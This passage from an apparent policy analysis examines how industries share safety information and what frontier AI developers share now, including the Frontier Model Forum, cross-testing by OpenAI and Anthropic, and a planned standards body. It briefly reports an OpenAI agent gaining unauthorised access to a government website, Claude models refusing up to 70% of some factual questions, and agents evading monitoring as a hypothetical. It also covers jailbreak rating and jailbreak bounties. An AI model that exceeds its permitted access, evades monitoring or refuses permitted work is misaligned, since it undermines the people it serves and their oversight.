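Security is the only field here with both a large system of free sharing and a working market. In 1998 the US government encouraged each major industry to set up a centre where firms could exchange warnings about attacks. Banks founded theirs the following year. Members pay a fee, can submit warnings anonymously, and mark each one to show how widely others may share it.

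These centres have lasted, but free-riding is common in at least one similar exchange. The Department of Homeland Security runs an automated system that passes on technical signs of cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gives legal protection to firms that contribute, which reduces their legal risk but has not given most firms a reason to share. In 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing, while well over a hundred were receiving. The department's inspector general later found that the amount of information shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one important contributor stopped.

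Bug bounties offer that reason by paying outsiders who find a security flaw in a company's product and report it privately. Matthew Finifter and colleagues studied the programmes for two web browsers, Chrome and Firefox, in 2013. Each cost less than $600,000 over three years, about as much as one full-time security researcher, and turned up roughly a quarter of the flaws the browser's makers fixed. This is some of the best evidence that paying for safety findings brings out more of them. But the sellers are mostly independent researchers with no competing browser to protect. For them *d* is zero, so the success of bounties doesn't show that rival companies would sell findings to each other.

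Some people also pay for the same flaws because they want them left unfixed. In 2019 Zerodium, a broker that resold such discoveries to governments, offered up to $2.5 million for a way into Android phones. Other buyers, such as the Zero Day Initiative, use flaws for defence. Since 2005 it has bought flaws, told the product's maker, and protected its own customers until a fix was ready. But Karthik Kannan and Rahul Telang showed in 2005 that a profit-seeking broker may earn more if firms that don't subscribe are attacked, since this makes a subscription more valuable. In their model, such a market nearly always served the public worse than a free public clearing house.

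Insurers also charge more for poor security, and some refuse to cover a firm unless its staff use a second proof of identity when they log in. In 2017, a year with two very large attacks, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of what they collected in premiums. Trout takes this as a sign that they had priced the risk fairly well. But the figure doesn't show whether their customers suffered fewer attacks, which we would need to know to conclude that insurance improves safety.

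### Drugs and food: sharing what costs little

Drug companies test new compounds on animals before giving them to people, and they used to leave most of the results in their archives. From 2010 to 2016, thirteen large companies pooled about 8,000 of these studies in a European project called eTOX. Lhasa Limited, a charity that makes software for predicting toxicity, was the intermediary, and companies could hide the chemical structures of sensitive compounds. Each member gained access to far more data than it contributed, and European public money paid the academic partners.

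The project produced a large database and better tools for predicting harm, but apparently no one measured whether fewer patients were hurt or fewer drugs failed. Most of the compounds were old or abandoned, so the companies gave up little by sharing them. They also had less reason than nuclear operators to fear one another's accidents, because a bad drug seldom turns patients against every manufacturer. They probably joined mainly to get access to the data, as in a swap.

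In 2013 inspectors found horsemeat in products sold across Europe as beef. A government review led by Chris Elliott, which Etienne quotes, found that British food companies were willing to pass intelligence about fraud to regulators but feared the legal consequences. It recommended a "safe haven" in which a third party would collect the information, remove the names and pass it on. About twenty companies set up the Food Industry Intelligence Network in 2015, and it has since grown. Members submit the results of tests of whether food matches its label, and receive anonymised results from the whole group.

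Most of this information concerns suppliers' wrongdoing, so a retailer can share it without admitting a failure of its own. Retailers that buy from the same suppliers also benefit when one of them catches a supplier cheating. The network's growth shows that firms find it useful, but nobody seems to have published a good estimate of its effect on fraud. Its members decide what to test, so a falling share of failed tests could mean that there is less fraud or that members are looking less hard for it.

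### Where sharing lasts

The most consistent feature is a trusted intermediary. INPO, NASA, MITRE, Lhasa and the food network all pass information from the firms that have it to other firms, and none of them competes with the contributors. But an intermediary can stay out of the market and still have a conflict of interest. The American Petroleum Institute didn't compete with the firms either, but its work as a lobbyist gave it a reason to prefer weak standards.

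Having a regulator in the background also matters, most clearly in nuclear power and aviation. Firms can also act together when they see a common threat, but they may have to see an accident first, as nuclear operators did at Three Mile Island.

Having few members helps when companies must reveal their own failures, as the 26 nuclear operators did. Group size seems less important when individuals make the reports, since aviation's scheme is open to hundreds of thousands of people. Some of these groups may also have grown because they succeeded, so their size is weak evidence of why they worked.

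In nearly all of these cases, the contributors gave up little of competitive value, and the laboratory results also suggest that sharing should be easiest under that condition. The closest to an exception is Eurochlor, an association of chlorine producers that sold similar products to similar customers. French interviewees told Etienne that its members learned a great deal from one another's incidents in the 1980s and made the industry safer. In the 1990s, financial investors bought much of the industry, and the sharing broke down.

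## What AI developers share now, and what each view would have them change

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, already share some safety information, mostly by talking. Their main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. The Forum is small, with revenue of $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). To join, a firm must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and means to contribute.

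### What the Forum's members agreed

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after working out its scope with their lawyers and engineers for about a year, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and "capabilities of concern". The last are abilities that could do large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

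Sharing under the agreement is voluntary, but the agreement limits what members may do with what they learn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. For instance, a member may use a shared finding to train a known safety fault out of a model, but not to make the model more attractive to customers. These limits work much like a licence and should lower *d*, the disclosure cost. Whether they do depends on enforcement, because an engineer can't easily forget a rival's idea when working on the next product. The full agreement isn't public, as the online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, so outsiders can't tell how the Forum would deal with a breach.

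By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had shared information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. Three months later the Forum reported that this had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but it did not say how many findings had been shared or who had supplied them. In the US government's automated system for sharing information about cyber threats, a few organisations contributed and many more received. The same could be true of the Forum without outsiders knowing.

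The Frontier Model Forum has also begun to standardise how its members rate jailbreaks. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a method for scoring a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of task it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Without a common scale, two firms may judge the same attack differently and spend time on a minor one while a serious one remains unfixed. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to check whether different assessors reach similar scores.

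In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported, citing unnamed people, that members were also sharing information about adversarial distillation. This is when someone trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a more capable one without its owner's permission. OpenAI confirmed its own part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Copying is partly a safety matter, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards. But a copy can also be sold at a lower price and take customers from every American developer, which gives the firms a commercial reason to help one another that most safety findings don't offer. Even so, the unnamed sources said that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what the companies exchanged.

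### Testing one another's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried something closer to a trade in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in simulated situations, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

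Neither company paid the other. Each gave access to its models and received the results of tests it had not designed, which might reveal faults it had not thought to look for. The companies then shared the results with everyone else by publishing them. Neither had to explain how it trained its models, so *d* was probably low. The exchange also survived a dispute. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, but said that access for safety testing would continue.

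Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, reported that the two companies were negotiating a legally binding version in September 2026. Each would get access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the data it collected. The promise matters because a tester collects the same answers someone would need to copy the model. The details come second-hand from unnamed sources, and Rai said the deal was incomplete and might change.

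The proposal would cover only models already on sale. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, reports that many employees of both companies believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. Cross-testing would therefore miss the models that worry them most. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes Elon Musk's proposal that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. That would catch faults earlier, but it would also show each tester how far ahead its rival was, which can be dangerous in some race models.

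### The planned standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also been talking outside the Forum. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane of OpenAI said in mid-September that the three had been working together on safety for several weeks. OpenAI also confirmed that they were developing an idea from Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes Hassabis as saying that its funding would need to be substantial and should come mostly from industry.

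The remaining details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Li Jia (2026), writing for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, adds that it would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and specify how laboratories should carry out their existing promises. The planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December.

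FINRA is an awkward model for a purely private body. A federal agency supervises it, and American law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join, so a brokerage can't escape its rules by leaving. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. Stan adds that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the new body would have.

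| Arrangement | Kind | Last known status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | Talk, with a contract limiting how members use what they learn | Running since 2025 | The Forum's own documents |
| Joint tests by OpenAI and Anthropic | Exchange | Completed in 2025 | Both companies' published results |
| Sharing about model copying | Talk | Under way in April 2026 | Unnamed sources; OpenAI confirmed its part |
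| Safety talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Talk | Under way in September 2026 | OpenAI, on the record |
| Standards body | Contract, if its rules bind members | Planned | OpenAI confirmed the idea; details from unnamed sources |
| Binding cross-testing deal | Contract for an exchange | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Unnamed sources |

No developer is known to pay another for a safety finding under any of these arrangements, but developers do pay outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic have each offered researchers up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that reliably defeats their safeguards on biological weapons. The Forum's founders and several philanthropists also created a fund of about $12 million for safety research, which awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. An earlier grant helped produce a 322-question test of whether a model can help with laboratory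 work on viruses, which developers' safety teams can now use. In effect, the donors bought an evaluation method for everyone, but the seller had no competing model to protect.

### Six firms instead of four

The Forum's size changes the results of the four-firm example. Suppose there are six firms, and each starts with a 12% chance of an accident that its five rivals' findings can cut to 2%. One transfer still saves each firm 1, so a sale between two firms can still benefit both only when *d* is below 2. But the six firms together now save 6, so the group gains at any *d* below 6. Outsiders save another 4, so society gains at any *d* below 10.

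As the number of firms grows, bilateral deals therefore cover a smaller share of the transfers that are worthwhile for the group. If disclosure costs were spread evenly between zero and the group's limit, sales between pairs would cover half of those transfers among four firms, a third among six and a fifth among ten. Real costs are unlikely to be spread so evenly, and if most findings have low disclosure costs, sales between pairs could still cover nearly all of the worthwhile transfers.

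A voluntary pool does not grow with the industry either. With six firms and a *d* of 2.5, it still stops at three members, since a fourth would gain more by staying out. The other three firms could then set up their own pool, and the members of each pool would have no reason to break it up. The firms would make 12 of the 30 possible transfers, and each would be 7 better off, compared with 17.5 if all six shared everything. Three of the Forum's six members are now planning a separate standards body, though that may be a coincidence.

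The six real firms are also less independent than the six in the example. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. An investor gains when the company it part-owns has fewer accidents, and loses less when that company gets ahead, so *d* should be lower between an investor and that company than between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Which safety information costs most to share

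The table sorts four kinds of safety information by likely disclosure cost, in the units of the example. The placements are judgements, because nobody has measured *d* for any of them.

| Information | Likely *d* | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat data, such as signs of an attack | Below 1 | It describes the attacker, who may try every firm |
| Incident reports | Below 1 for a short warning, above 1 for full records | Details show how a system works and may be used in court |
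| Evaluation methods | Between 1 and 2, sometimes more | A good test is expensive to build and can guide a rival's training |
| Alignment techniques | Above 2, sometimes above 6 | Many also make the product better |

The Forum's agreement mostly covers information that gives competitors little advantage, which is also the kind that firms in other industries have kept sharing. The exception is capabilities of concern, since a warning about one also reveals how advanced the sender's model is.

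Sharing incident reports may hurt a firm more than their commercial content suggests, because the reports are embarrassing. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that acts with little supervision, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website with health statistics. Australia's prime minister made this public on 23 September, and his government later called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. The delay could reflect slow detection as well as reluctance to report. Either way, an early warning would have helped other developers whose agents might do the same.

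For evaluation methods, *d* leaves out a further danger. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may itself contain useful instructions. A price that compensates the developer for lost sales would not make such material safe to share. The Forum has proposed three levels of access to the results of these tests: open to the public, limited to trusted experts, and closed to everyone outside the firm.

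### A forum with clearer rules

Supporters of talk would mostly build on what exists. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that strengthening trusted channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. He also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He wanted channels to favour useful signals over a large number of reports.

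The Forum advises defining narrowly what members exchange and who needs it. It also warns that firms would say less if a discussion in the forum triggered a legal duty to report to the government. The online comment on the Forum proposes also using private channels for safety research that laboratories don't want to publish, because lawyers and press officers may approve sharing with a few rivals more readily than publication. That could bring some alignment research into the forum by avoiding the drawbacks of publicity, but firms would still face the disadvantage of helping a competitor.

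The forum would also need rules against collusion, such as sending engineers rather than executives and keeping prices and release dates off the agenda.

The most serious objection is that a firm can attend every meeting, learn what the others know and never mention its own best findings. The Forum could make this harder by publishing how many findings each member contributed and how many of those the other members used. Counting alone would reward trivial reports, but the Forum could use the new jailbreak scores to give more credit for serious ones. Neither the counts nor the scores would reveal a finding that a firm had kept to itself.

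### Payment for findings

Supporters of a market would start by opening developers' existing bounties to rivals. If a researcher at one company found that a jailbreak also worked on a competitor's model, the competitor would pay the researcher's company for it. A neutral assessor could use the Forum's scoring method to score the jailbreak before the buyer saw it, which would ease the problem that a buyer can't judge information without receiving it.

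Payment would help most where *d* is between 1 and 2, as it probably is for many evaluation methods and detailed accounts of incidents. A developer could license an alignment technique for a flat fee.

A joint fund could go beyond deals between pairs of firms. Suppose firm A has a finding and *d* is 2.5. If A gives it to five rivals, A loses 12.5 and gains only 5 in safety, so it needs 7.5 to break even. Each of the other five gains 5 from the five transfers, so each could pay A 1.5 and still be 3.5 better off. The Forum already manages a research fund, which its members could in principle use to buy findings from individual members on behalf of them all.

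But each developer would rather let the others pay. Payment could also lead developers to stop sharing threat data for free, which is a reason to keep that data and urgent warnings outside the fund. A developer that buys an alignment technique may also use it to release a more powerful model sooner, leaving other firms and the public no safer.

### A binding pool

Those who want to combine talk and trade would have the developers negotiate one contract as a group, binding only once every named firm had signed. The contract might require members to send warnings free within a few days, share all results from an agreed set of tests, and offer fixes at a fixed fee. Firms that would lose unusually much by disclosing would need compensation or an exemption.

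Such a contract needs someone who can notice when a result is missing. Auditors hired under the White House accord of September 2026, in which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to police themselves, may be able to do this. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no announced duty to pass findings to other developers. But if the contract allowed it, an auditor who worked for several developers could serve as an intermediary, which the longest-lasting arrangements in other industries have had. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, so they would have to find auditors separately.

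The planned standards body could administer the pool, but opponents object most to this part. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes a related complaint about Anthropic's proposals for mandatory rules, arguing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs while start-ups can't. Fees that rise with a developer's size would partly answer Sacks, but Gomez's complaint would remain unless smaller firms also had a vote on the rules.

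Some large firms may not want to join. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta favours leaving each developer responsible for its own products. Yet it belongs to the Forum and has signed its sharing agreement, so a firm may accept voluntary talk while refusing anything binding.

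### Developers in China

Each firm that stays outside a pool lowers the highest *d* at which sharing is worthwhile for its members. If only four of the six firms sign, a transfer saves the members a total of 4 instead of 6. A contract that required every developer in the world to sign before it took effect would probably never take effect, but without that requirement, developers who didn't sign could free-ride.

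By the same arithmetic, members have a reason to help outsiders. A finding that makes a fifth firm safer saves the four members a total of 4, as much as a transfer among themselves, as long as *d* is the same. If safety were the only consideration, American developers should want to share their warnings and fixes with Chinese developers.

In practice *d* is much higher across that border. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicitly extracting Claude's abilities, and it had already barred Chinese-controlled companies from using the model. Forum members now share some information to stop such copying, so they are unlikely to invite Chinese laboratories to join. Export controls also restrict what American firms may send them.

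Chinese developers don't reveal much. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D for information sharing and DeepSeek a D-minus, while Anthropic got a B-plus and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-minus. Some developers outside China also got low grades, including the American developer xAI with a D and France's Mistral with a D-minus. The grades cover openness in general rather than exchanges with rivals.

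Publishing short warnings may be the most that firms can do by themselves. A warning that a common training method leads agents to evade monitoring, for example, would help a developer in Hangzhou as much as one in San Francisco, and it would reveal little that customers pay for. A market for safety information would be unlikely to do better, because distrust and export controls hinder selling information as much as sharing it for free.

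Governments could open other channels. In the most recent attempt, ten AI companies and six governments backed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November 2026, promising early warnings and some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere among the companies. The American and Chinese governments had not signed, and neither had Google or Meta.

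### Harm to the public

Even a pool of all six firms would ignore the 4 that outsiders gain from each transfer. So when *d* is between 6 and 10, the firms would all agree not to share a finding, even though society would be better off if they did.

Governments can require disclosure instead. On 10 November 2026, Australia announced plans for a law that would require frontier developers to notify it rapidly of incidents and accept independent evaluation, with significant penalties for failing to comply. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) cautions that there is no draft legislation yet and that the government has not defined which companies the law would cover. In the United States, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked at the end of November for mandatory audits and for government power to block training or release, but Congress had passed no such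 law.

Mandatory reports help other developers only if the regulator passes on the cause and the fix. Requiring them could also make firms more guarded about what they share privately, as the Forum fears. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, and it would send lesser faults and near misses through voluntary channels. Aviation maintains both mandatory and voluntary reporting by limiting how the regulator may use voluntary reports. Australia's announcement did not address similar limits for incident reports, but a government review published the same day recommended exploring protections for firms that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.
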